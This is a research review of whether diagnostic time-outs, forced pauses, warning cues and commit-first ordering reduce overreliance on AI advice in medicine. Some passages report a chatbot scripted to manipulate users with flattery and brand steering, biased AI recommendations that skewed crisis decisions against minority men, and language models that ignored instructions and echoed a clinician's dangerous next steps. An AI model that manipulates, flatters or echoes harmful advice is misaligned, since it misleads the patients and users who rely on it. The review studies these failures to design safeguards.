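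In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) had physicians in Switzerland diagnose difficult cases and then return to them. Accuracy rose between the first and final diagnosis, regardless of which kind of evidence the physicians looked for while reflecting. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* describes a dermatology experiment with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. One group reflected on each of 12 images, while the other spent that time on an unrelated task. Reflection improved accuracy but not calibration, the match between how sure the students were and how often they were right.

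Not every experiment has found a benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) compared first impressions with a short and a long version of guided reflection among 186 students. Neither version improved diagnostic accuracy. Lambe had rated guided reflection among the most consistently successful methods in an earlier review, but she and her colleagues note that it takes a lot of time and could, in theory, have unintended consequences because of cognitive bias. For example, a doctor who lists the findings in favour of a wrong diagnosis might become more attached to it.

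Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give an idea of the average effect. Both express it as a standardised difference:

effect size = (average accuracy with the method − average accuracy without it) / standard deviation of the scores

*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 participants and found an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). It gives no pooled effect for checklists, training against bias or any other method because the studies had too many methodological problems.

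In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) looked more broadly at tools that doctors could use at work. Results varied widely across the 29 studies they included (2,732 participants), but much of the variation disappeared when they removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool before the test. The remaining studies gave an effect size of 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29).

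With an effect of 0.20, a typical doctor using the tool would score higher than about 58% of doctors without it, and with 0.38, higher than about 65%. On a hypothetical test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the gains would be 3 points and just under 6. The lower estimate is probably the better guide for a hospital that hands out a card with little training. Even that estimate assumes doctors use the card as participants in an experiment do, and the Michigan doctors did not use it in most shifts. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues consider the gain small but clinically important, and they call for larger studies and evaluations in practice.

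### More time, better questions or new information

A time-out gives doctors extra time and questions to consider, and it may give them new information. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes reflection as a diagnostic "time out" and reports that it is unclear whether the gains come from less bias or from more time.

The experiments suggest that a break does little to help doctors who don't use it to re-examine the evidence. In the dermatology study, both groups had an interval before their final answer, and the group that spent it looking at the images again did better. However, the comparison does not show that the structured questions helped, because the other students might have improved just as much by looking at the images again without the questions.

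*Think Twice* gives some reason to suspect that the benefit comes from going back to the case at all. If physicians gain as much whichever evidence they look for, the exact wording on a time-out card may matter less than its designers hope, and a short card, which is easier to use, might be enough. But participants in these experiments did as the researchers asked. On a ward, a doctor told only to "look again" may glance at the chart and move on, while naming two findings that don't fit the diagnosis is harder to do at a glance.

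The effect of new information is harder to study. A written case contains every fact the participant will get, so it cannot show what happens when a nurse mentions a swollen calf or a patient remembers a long journey. Experiments with written cases may therefore underestimate how much a team gains from a time-out at the bedside.

The closest evidence comes from colleagues reviewing each other's patients. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which systematic cross-checks between emergency physicians were associated with a lower risk of adverse events. The Michigan researchers, citing work on such discussions, put the reduction at nearly 5 percentage points. These results don't isolate the value of new information, because a colleague can also contribute knowledge and a fresh view of the case. They do suggest that a time-out with a second person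 is more useful than one a doctor holds alone. On present evidence, re-examining the case explains the gains better than extra time does. The evidence that new information helps comes mainly from individual cases and these studies of colleagues.

### Bias or missing knowledge?

Pat Croskerry, the emergency physician who co-wrote the 2011 proposal for diagnostic checklists, attributes many diagnostic errors to cognitive bias. Norman, Sherbino and Sandra Monteiro put more of the blame on gaps in knowledge. The two explanations imply different things about what a time-out can do.

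If bias is the main problem, the doctor already knows what she needs to make the right diagnosis, and a well-chosen question should be enough. The doctor in the invented heart failure case knew that a blood clot can cause breathlessness, but the old diagnosis had kept her from considering one. Doctors will often be unable to answer the question if the main problem is a lack of knowledge. A junior doctor who has never learned how botulism looks in a child could spend an hour on "What else could this be?" without thinking of it, and needs a list of possible causes, a textbook or a senior colleague.

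An experiment by Mamede on availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, supports the bias explanation. According to Health Imaging's *JAMA: Reflective reasoning hones diagnostic accuracy*, a single encounter with a disease made second-year residents more likely to wrongly diagnose that disease in later cases that resembled it. A lack of knowledge cannot easily explain these errors, since the residents had not forgotten anything in between.

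But when Staal, Alsma and colleagues used the same method on their 117 residents, they did not produce the bias. Residents who had just seen a disease were not significantly more likely to give that diagnosis wrongly. In an exploratory analysis, the errors that looked like bias took 115 seconds on average, the same as correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136 seconds. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant, though faster bias-like errors would fit Croskerry's description of confident, rapid mistakes.

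Other evidence, however, suggests that some diagnostic errors come from a lack of knowledge. Khan and colleagues found that fourth-year trainees made significantly fewer errors than first-year trainees on the same ten cases. They also cite a study of hospital records that attributed clinical errors to insufficient knowledge. A systematic review, *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, describes an education programme between primary care physicians and neurosurgeons that reduced diagnostic errors by 77%. This is one study of a specific kind of teaching and provides no evidence about time-outs, but it shows how much errors can fall when doctors are taught something they didn't know. Comparisons of junior and senior doctors are less conclusive, because further training may also teach doctors to recognise their own habits of error.

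O'Sullivan and Schofield argue that missing knowledge does not explain their results, because they designed their cases to require no advanced knowledge and experienced doctors made the same mistakes as students. Yet the SLOW checklist, which they designed to counter bias, did not help these doctors. A checklist may fail to remove a doctor's bias, so evidence that biases cause errors does not show that time-outs prevent them.

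Checklists that supply knowledge might be expected to do better than those that only warn about bias, but the results are mixed here too:

- Ely and Graber tested their own checklists in a pilot randomised trial in 2015 and, as Khan and colleagues report, found no significant effect.
- Khan and colleagues gave lists of possible diagnoses to 18 trainees and none to another 18, and found no significant difference (p = 0.56).
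- Khan and colleagues also cite experiments in which such lists improved medical students' performance, and a study comparing checklists against bias with checklists for retrieving knowledge in the reading of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), in which checklists made no significant difference.
- *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* describes earlier experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to verify their reading of an electrocardiogram or their examination of a heart valve. The relative benefit was similar for novices and experts.

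Reviews of real errors have not settled the dispute, partly because bias and missing knowledge look alike in medical records. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* divides the causes of error into cognitive ones, such as misinterpreting a result; system-related ones, such as an unavailable test; and "no-fault" ones, such as a disease with unusual symptoms. Bias and missing knowledge would both count as cognitive causes. A reviewer who sees that nobody considered an embolus cannot tell from the record whether the doctor was fixed on another diagnosis or did not know that an embolus could present that way.

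The experiments on reflection are easier to explain if both causes operate. Reflection may work by helping doctors retrieve and reorganise what they already know. It would then do little for easy cases, where the first answer is usually right, or for cases beyond the doctor's knowledge. It would mainly help with cases the doctor could solve but has not yet solved. The 2008 experiment fits this account, since reflection helped only with complex cases. Lambe's students may have known too little for reflection to help, but the Brazilian students did improve, so seniority alone does not predict who will benefit.

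A team planning a time-out should therefore pair the questions with a way to find answers. A list of causes for the patient's main symptom is easy to provide, and a colleague from another specialty may know of a disease that nobody on the team has seen. The questions on the card are then most useful for deciding which of these the team needs.

A related question is whether doctors can tell when they need a time-out. In the 2021 experiment, residents who were more confident on average were hardly more accurate, with differences in confidence explaining only about 3% of the differences in accuracy. But each resident tended to be more confident about correct diagnoses than about wrong ones, by roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale. A doctor's doubt about a particular patient is therefore worth acting on. However, a hospital will miss many of the errors if it leaves time-outs to the doctors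 who generally feel unsure.

### The ADEPT programme

A larger study in American hospitals could provide better evidence. *Achieving diagnostic excellence through prevention and teamwork (ADEPT) study protocol* (Schnipper, Raffel and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme at 16 hospitals covering patients admitted between September 2022 and June 2026. Each month, every hospital reviews ten randomly chosen cases in which a patient died, moved to intensive care or needed an emergency response team. Two trained reviewers with no connection to the case decide whether a diagnostic error occurred. The hospitals also test ways to reduce these errors and receive reports on their own error rates.

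The researchers will use an interrupted time series, comparing the trend in errors before and after the programme began. Repeated measurements will let them distinguish a change at the start of the programme from an improvement already under way. The Brigham study could not make this distinction because it had only one period before and one after.

WashU's *Hospitalists take next steps to Implement Diagnostic Accuracy Improvements* (2025) gives 6 October 2025 as the launch date for a joint measure called the Diagnostic Cross-Check. The group had previously found that about 1 in 13 medical inpatients could have received an accurate diagnosis sooner. If the measure launched on time, the study would have about nine months of admissions with which to evaluate it. BiotechHunter's *Achieving Diagnostic Excellence Through Prevention and Teamwork*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists a planned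 enrolment of 7,200 and a completion date of 30 September 2026.

As of early October 2026, the group does not appear to have published results on whether errors fell. If errors fell, it will be hard to tell how much the Cross-Check contributed, because the hospitals also received regular reports on their own mistakes and could choose other measures to suit their problems.

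## Do forced pauses reduce overreliance on AI?

A pause after AI advice has a narrower purpose than an ordinary time-out. It should help people notice when a particular suggestion is wrong, without making them reject suggestions that are right. Researchers have mostly studied this with forced pauses, which make users wait, answer a question or reason before accepting advice. In the best-known experiment, people with forced pauses accepted wrong advice less often but did not make better decisions overall. In a later experiment on mental health emergencies, forced pauses did not reduce the influence of biased advice. Much of the evidence comes from members of the public doing short online tasks, so it is better evidence of how people in general treat AI advice than of how doctors do.

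### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, into AI research from medicine. Designers of AI tools had hoped that users would catch the AI's mistakes if it explained its suggestions, but in earlier experiments people who saw explanations still followed wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely make the effort to read each explanation critically, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. If so, a better explanation would make little difference unless something also made people think about it.

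They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the results of 199. Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI gave correct advice for three-quarters of the meals. For the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in the photograph and suggested replacing an ingredient already low in carbohydrate.

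The experiment included three forced pauses:

- **On demand:** The AI's suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to pay more attention to advice they had asked for.
- **Update:** Participants made a decision alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. This is a commit-first order, and earlier work had found that people decide better when they see the AI's answer second.
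- **Wait:** Participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. They might use the time to form their own idea and then check the AI's explanation against it.

For comparison, two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. One of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Some participants also worked with no AI. The table gives the results for the first of the two choices, which ingredient to remove.

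| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced pauses reduced overreliance substantially, from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same meals right, so the pauses recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. When Buçinca and colleagues looked at the complete decision, including the replacement ingredient, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found no significant differences between the three forced pauses, so a hospital can't use this experiment to choose between a delay and having clinicians commit to an answer first.

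Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, even though participants caught more of the AI's errors. The likely reason is that they also rejected more of its good advice. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, so:

accuracy on all meals = 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong + 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right

With the table's figures, this equation gives an accuracy of about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with a forced pause when the AI was right. Choosing correctly on these meals meant accepting the advice, so underreliance rose from roughly 28% to 33%. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, and the five-point difference could be chance. If the difference is real, a forced pause would have lowered overall accuracy with a more reliable AI. With an AI that erred on 10% of meals, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of about 66% with immediate advice and 63% with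 a forced pause.

The participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, and nobody would be hurt if they chose the wrong ingredient. A doctor has better reasons to check and knows more about the subject, but is also busier. Buçinca and colleagues expect their findings to apply more widely because experts also use mental shortcuts in serious decisions, though they acknowledge testing only one low-stakes task.

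### Who benefits and who objects

On five-point scales, participants rated the forced pauses as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64). They also liked the pauses slightly less (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but these two differences could be due to chance.

When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least and found hardest. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a design works and how willing people are to use it. However, participants rated each design after using it, and someone who has just caught the AI making several mistakes has good reason to trust it less. Some of the lower ratings may therefore reflect successful checking rather than annoyance at the pause.

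The benefit also seemed to depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants in half by score. When the AI was wrong, the higher-scoring half got the complete decision right 2% of the time with immediate advice and 11% with a forced pause. In the lower-scoring half, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

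Buçinca and colleagues worry that forced pauses could widen the gap between these groups, since people who enjoy thinking already did much better on the task. But the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because both groups gained almost equally on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% correct among those who enjoyed thinking more and from 9% to 26% among the others. Also, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

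When the AI's advice appeared immediately, people who enjoy thinking accepted wrong advice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for other participants. The main reason is that the other participants more often chose an ingredient that was neither correct nor the AI's suggestion. A low rate of overreliance can therefore come from poor judgment as well as careful checking. Researchers who test a safeguard with clinicians should count correct decisions as well as rejected advice, because a doctor can reject wrong advice and still make the wrong decision.

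The participants who enjoyed thinking seemed to gain most from forced pauses, but they liked them less than immediate advice. The others had no clear preference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adapting the pause to the person and the case, and using the strongest versions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* takes up this approach and treats need for cognition as a particularly relevant difference between users.

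It is hard to say where doctors would fall on need for cognition. Medical training probably attracts people who don't mind effort, which would favour forced pauses. However, need for cognition is a stable trait, so it doesn't capture how a doctor's willingness to think hard can change by the twentieth patient of a night shift. A hospital that wanted to adapt its pauses would probably learn more from the doctor's workload than from a personality questionnaire.

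### Biased advice about mental health emergencies

In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, published in *Scientific Reports*, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested forced pauses with 373 participants, who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry with recommendations from a biased AI. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), three forced pauses failed to reduce the bias, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

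In an earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to mental health crises by calling for either medical help or the police. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men.

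Forced pauses may have worked better in the nutrition experiment because the AI's mistake was visible. A participant who looked at the photograph again could see the ingredient that the AI had missed. Biased advice is harder to catch because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. If an AI recommends calling the police for an agitated man, that may be defensible, but the person deciding can't see that the same AI recommended an ambulance for a similar man of another race. The bias appears only when someone compares many cases, so thinking longer about one may not reveal it.

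The experiments also measured different things. Buçinca and colleagues counted how often people followed advice that was clearly wrong, while Vejandla and colleagues looked for a reduction in bias. A pause could make participants reject some bad recommendations without removing the difference in how they treat two groups of patients. Forced pauses in the nutrition experiment also did not significantly reduce overreliance on the harder, complete decision, so the two results differ less than they first appear to. Neither study ran both tasks with the same pauses and participants, so these explanations remain guesses.

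Both kinds of error occur in medicine. In the shoulder case, the dislocation was visible on the first radiographs, so a pause that made the radiologist look again could have helped. A risk score that consistently underestimates illness in one group of patients is more like the biased advice about emergencies. A doctor who pauses over a single low score has nothing to compare it with, so the hospital has to check the tool's results across many patients to find the problem.

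The experiment with police and medical calls also found that, without any pause, participants kept their original, unbiased decisions when the AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations. A recommendation tells the user what to do, such as "call the police", while a flag reports something about the case, such as a possible risk of violence, and leaves the decision to the user. This suggests that a hospital should consider how its AI words advice before adding a pause. Flags may not help with every error, because a flag can also be wrong.

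### Partial explanations

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of the AI's reasoning, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with this method. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest route through a network in which each link had a length. In the other, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

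Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues found them less effective than showing the complete solution. This is hard to reconcile with the theory behind forced pauses, which predicts that people check more carefully when the AI leaves some of the work to them.

Five earlier experiments by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, with 731 participants, may explain this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that explanations in those experiments reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A full explanation of a route may make checking very easy, since the user can follow the links and add up their lengths. A partial explanation leaves the user some of the searching, and a tired user may prefer to trust the AI.

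Medical explanations also differ in how easily doctors can use them to check an AI's answer. If an AI marks the place on a radiograph where it sees a fracture, the radiologist can look there in a few seconds. But if a decision support system estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 80% and lists the ten measurements that contributed most, the doctor still has to work out whether the patient has sepsis, because the list does little to show whether the answer is right. Even the mark on the radiograph doesn't draw attention to anything the AI missed.

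Asking a question may be more useful than leaving out part of an explanation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which people judged arguments better when the AI presented its assessment as a question than when it stated an explanation or gave no feedback. A medical version might ask "Does the clear chest radiograph fit heart failure?" instead of stating that the diagnosis is uncertain. A colleague would ask a similar question in a time-out, but the software has to identify which question matters, and it will not ask about the radiograph if it has missed it.

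### The Lahore trial of warning cues

The Lahore group that had misled trained physicians with planted errors later tested warning cues as a possible remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to receive advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without the cues. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult the advice. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

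Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be very small or nearly twice as large as measured. The study is a preprint, and the group plans to release the participants' data when a journal publishes it.

The warning had two parts. One showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light for the particular case. The trial's registration, which Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title, explains how the researchers planned to set the colour. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers took the mean:

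*m* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) / 3

If *b* is ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, the colours were:

- **Red** if *m* was below *b*.
- **Orange** if *m* was above *b* but below 100%.
- **Green** if *m* was 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% have a mean of 70%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% have a mean of 90%, so it is orange. The light is green only if all three models' ratings are 100%. Physicians saw a standard safety warning even when the light was green.

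One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, had also supplied the advice, so only two of the ratings came from other models. That probably mattered less in the trial than it would in a hospital, because the researchers had altered the wrong recommendations themselves, and GPT-5.1 might easily detect an error it had not made. When a model produces its own wrong answer, the same gap in its knowledge may lead it to rate that answer as correct. Models from other companies may share the gap if they were trained on similar texts. The traffic light could therefore be less accurate for mistakes an AI makes itself than for planted ones.

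The trial tested cues that appeared when a physician opened the panel with ChatGPT's advice. It did not test a pause, because nothing in the registered design made anyone wait, answer a question or give a reason. Unlike a 30-second wait before every suggestion, the light could direct suspicion at particular cases. An accurate light could reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance much, because physicians would have less reason to doubt good advice.

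A red light also adds information, since it means other models flagged the recommendation as doubtful. Physicians may have done better because they thought harder, or because they used the light as a second opinion. If they mostly followed the light, they might also follow it when it was wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with live fact-checkers in which mistaken warnings turned people away from accurate information. A red light on a correct diagnosis could have the same effect.

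The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues, because physicians received both or neither. The reminder about ChatGPT's average accuracy might have produced most of the gain. If so, a hospital could print one sentence above the advice and avoid the expense of running extra models. Or the traffic light might have produced all of it. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: no cue, the accuracy figure, the traffic light, and both.

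*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group's earlier trial, found that wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The 7.6-point gain in the later trial does not show that the cues undid half of that harm. The later trial used a newer version of ChatGPT and different physicians, and it had no group with error-free advice to show how much the planted errors lowered scores. Neither trial's scores directly measure overreliance or underreliance.

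### Adding a forced answer to a warning

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a warning alone with a warning that also required a response. They studied manipulation by chatbots, such as flattery or favouring a brand, which differs from medical error but also involves advice that users should resist. 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn them.

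People who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations, compared with 53.7% for those warned at the moment of manipulation. Participants who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other group. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without a forced response.

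The experiment had about 30 people in each group, too few to show that a forced response made the warnings less effective, but there was no sign that the extra effort helped. The forced response may have failed because it interrupted people who were trying to do something else. In the nutrition experiment, participants made one decision at a time, and the pause came just before each decision. A conversation with a chatbot has many turns, most of them harmless, and people who have to keep stopping may start typing whatever dismisses the prompt.

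When a clinician discusses a case with an LLM, a prompt to pause after every answer would interrupt the discussion, while a single pause before the clinician orders treatment might be easier to take seriously. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that people give to LLMs, notes that forced pauses may worsen automation bias in some settings. It also mentions alert fatigue, in which physicians see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

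The experiment also suggests that a safeguard can improve decisions even when users rarely report errors. Participants could flag manipulative messages, but 80% never did, and those who received warnings did not report greater awareness afterwards. Yet participants who received only warnings followed less of the bad advice. A hospital that counted only doctors' reports of AI errors might therefore miss a real improvement in their decisions.

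### From online experiments to a trial with patients

None of these experiments tested a full diagnostic time-out after AI advice with real patients. The forced pauses were short, and participants worked alone with a fixed set of facts. A time-out might work better than a forced pause on a screen because the team can gather new facts. It might also work worse because staff have to repeat it for months, while participants in an experiment finish within an hour or two.

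A useful trial would compare three groups of patients whose clinicians all receive the same AI advice. Clinicians would work as usual in the first group, take an ordinary break before acting in the second, and hold the full time-out in the third. The second group would show whether extra time alone was enough to reduce overreliance. Researchers would have to count how often clinicians accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice, and also measure delays and harm to patients.

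The trial would need to be large, because a time-out can reduce overreliance only when the AI is wrong. Suppose the time-out halves overreliance from 40% to 20%, as in the hypothetical example earlier. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 80 patients with wrong AI advice in each of two groups. That means about 800 patients per group if the AI errs in 10% of cases, and about 2,600 if it errs in 3%. These numbers assume that patients are independent. But a hospital would probably assign whole wards to either use the time-out or not, since doctors can't easily forget a time-out when they move to the next patient. The trial would then need still more patients.

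Researchers would also need to establish when the AI was wrong. They can't use the treating doctor's final diagnosis, because a doctor who accepted the AI's mistake may have recorded it. Independent reviewers would have to follow the patients long enough to see how the illness developed, and judge each diagnosis without knowing what the AI had suggested or which group the patient was in. In a separate review, they could examine whether new information or closer scrutiny of the AI's advice had changed the team's mind.

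## Should clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer?

In a commit-first order, the clinician records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, and can then keep or change that judgment. A radiologist who has already examined a whole shoulder film and written down the findings should be harder to mislead than one who opens the image with a fracture already marked by the AI. But people dislike taking back an answer they have just given, so a clinician who commits to a wrong diagnosis may anchor on it and reject correct AI advice. A commit-first order could therefore lower overreliance while raising underreliance.

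Two experiments, one with physicians and the other with veterinary radiologists, directly compared deciding before seeing the AI's answer with seeing the answer first. Neither found a clear difference in overall accuracy. Their results differ on smaller points, which give some idea of when the order matters.

### Three ways to time the AI's answer

Software can show the AI's answer together with the case, which radiologists call concurrent reading. It can withhold the answer until the clinician has recorded a judgment, which radiologists call sequential or second-reader use. Or it can show the answer only when the clinician asks. UCLA Health gives the usual argument for delay, which is that an immediate answer can bias the interpretation, while a later one may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills by making them work through the case themselves.

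Showing the AI's answer on request is hard to compare with a fixed order, because the clinician chooses the order each time. A doctor who clicks straight away sees the AI's answer first. One who clicks after ten minutes has probably formed a view, but nobody can check what it was. About three in ten physicians in the first Lahore trial never clicked. Among the lay participants in the nutrition experiment, asking for the advice and answering first gave similar results. The comparisons among clinicians are between seeing the AI's answer first and answering first.

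### A trial of AI as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians should decide before or after seeing the AI's answer. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which order was used.

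The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4 and could read its analysis before writing anything. The 43 in the clinician-first group first answered each case using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and had to either keep or revise those answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

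The clinician-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% afterwards. The AI-first group scored 85%. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the answer that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). However, this was one of several comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory.

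Physicians who answered first did change their minds, mostly for the better. On a four-point scale for the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Thirteen of the gains were three or four points, while all but one of the losses were a single point. No such figures exist for the AI-first group because nobody knows what those physicians would have answered alone. Whether or not answering first reduces anchoring, it lets a hospital that stores the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer count how often its clinicians accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

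The AI-first physicians averaged 631 seconds per case and the clinician-first physicians 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the clinician-first physicians had not always followed the instructions. Without them, the gap widened to 92 seconds and was unlikely to be due to chance, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

The AI's answers scored 87% on average, so seeing them early was unlikely to do much harm. If errors had been planted in half the cases, as in Lahore, the AI-first group would have been at greater risk of being misled. The trial is therefore better evidence about which order works better with an accurate AI than about which is safer when the AI is wrong.

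### When the AI anchors on the clinician

Having clinicians decide first can also bias the AI's answer if the AI sees what they wrote. Everett and colleagues tested a system that was instructed to disregard the physician's input and list diagnoses independently, but the input still influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases.

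In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published case records. Each model analysed the case alone, then again after reading a simulated clinician's opinion. When that opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often than they had alone, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with a high reasoning setting showed no measurable drop.

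The models also repeated dangerous advice. Lopez and colleagues gave the simulated clinician next steps that a doctor without the right diagnosis might plausibly suggest, and had physicians rate the harm each could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11%.

An expert's opinion had the opposite effect, raising the share of lists with the correct diagnosis by 20.4 points on average. Some of that gain must have come from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. The expert's opinion adds little for clinicians who already had the right diagnosis on their own list.

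A simple remedy is for the software to generate and store the AI's answer from the case data before passing on any of the clinician's conclusions. The clinician can then discuss any differences with the AI. When doctors use an ordinary chatbot, it helps to ask for its answer before giving their opinion, or to say how unsure they are of it. Lopez and colleagues tested explicit signals of uncertainty on three models, and in all three the signals recovered the accuracy lost to misleading opinions.

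In the randomised trial, the clinician-first group may have done slightly worse on next steps than the AI-first group because physicians stuck to their own answers, or because the AI's output drew on those answers and so added less. The trial's design cannot separate these two explanations.

### Sequential and concurrent reading of images

Image-reading software usually has no access to the radiologist's opinion, so radiology experiments better isolate how clinicians respond to the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, the pet healthcare company. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates immediately. The other eight made a provisional decision on every finding before seeing the estimates, and could then revise their decisions.

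Final decisions matched the AI's on 91% of findings with concurrent reading and 89% with commit-first reading. The gap looks small because most findings are absent from most dogs, and readers and the AI agree that they are absent. When the AI flagged a finding as present, readers reported it 71% of the time with concurrent reading and 65% with commit-first reading.

Overall accuracy was 91% and 90%, compared with 94% for the AI alone. Fogliato and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right for findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the correct answer is most certain there. Each finding is either present or absent, so a reader who is wrong when the AI is wrong has accepted the AI's answer. The accuracies therefore convert directly into the two rates of misplaced reliance.

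| | AI shown at once | Commit-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overreliance (wrong advice accepted) | 38% | 34% |
| Underreliance (right advice rejected) | 4% | 6% |

The differences are small enough to be chance, but both go in the direction that the theory of anchoring predicts. Taken at face value, the commit-first order saves 4 errors for every 100 pieces of wrong advice and costs 2 for every 100 pieces of right advice. It reduces errors overall only if

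4*e* > 2(1 − *e*), that is, if *e* > 1/3

where *e* is the AI's error rate. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. At that rate readers would mishandle about 6% of its advice with concurrent reading and nearly 8% with the commit-first order.

The study was small. The radiologists had a single image and no clinical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. Earlier experiments with lay people, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, were also inconclusive. One found marginal gains from asking people for their own prediction first, and another found no difference.

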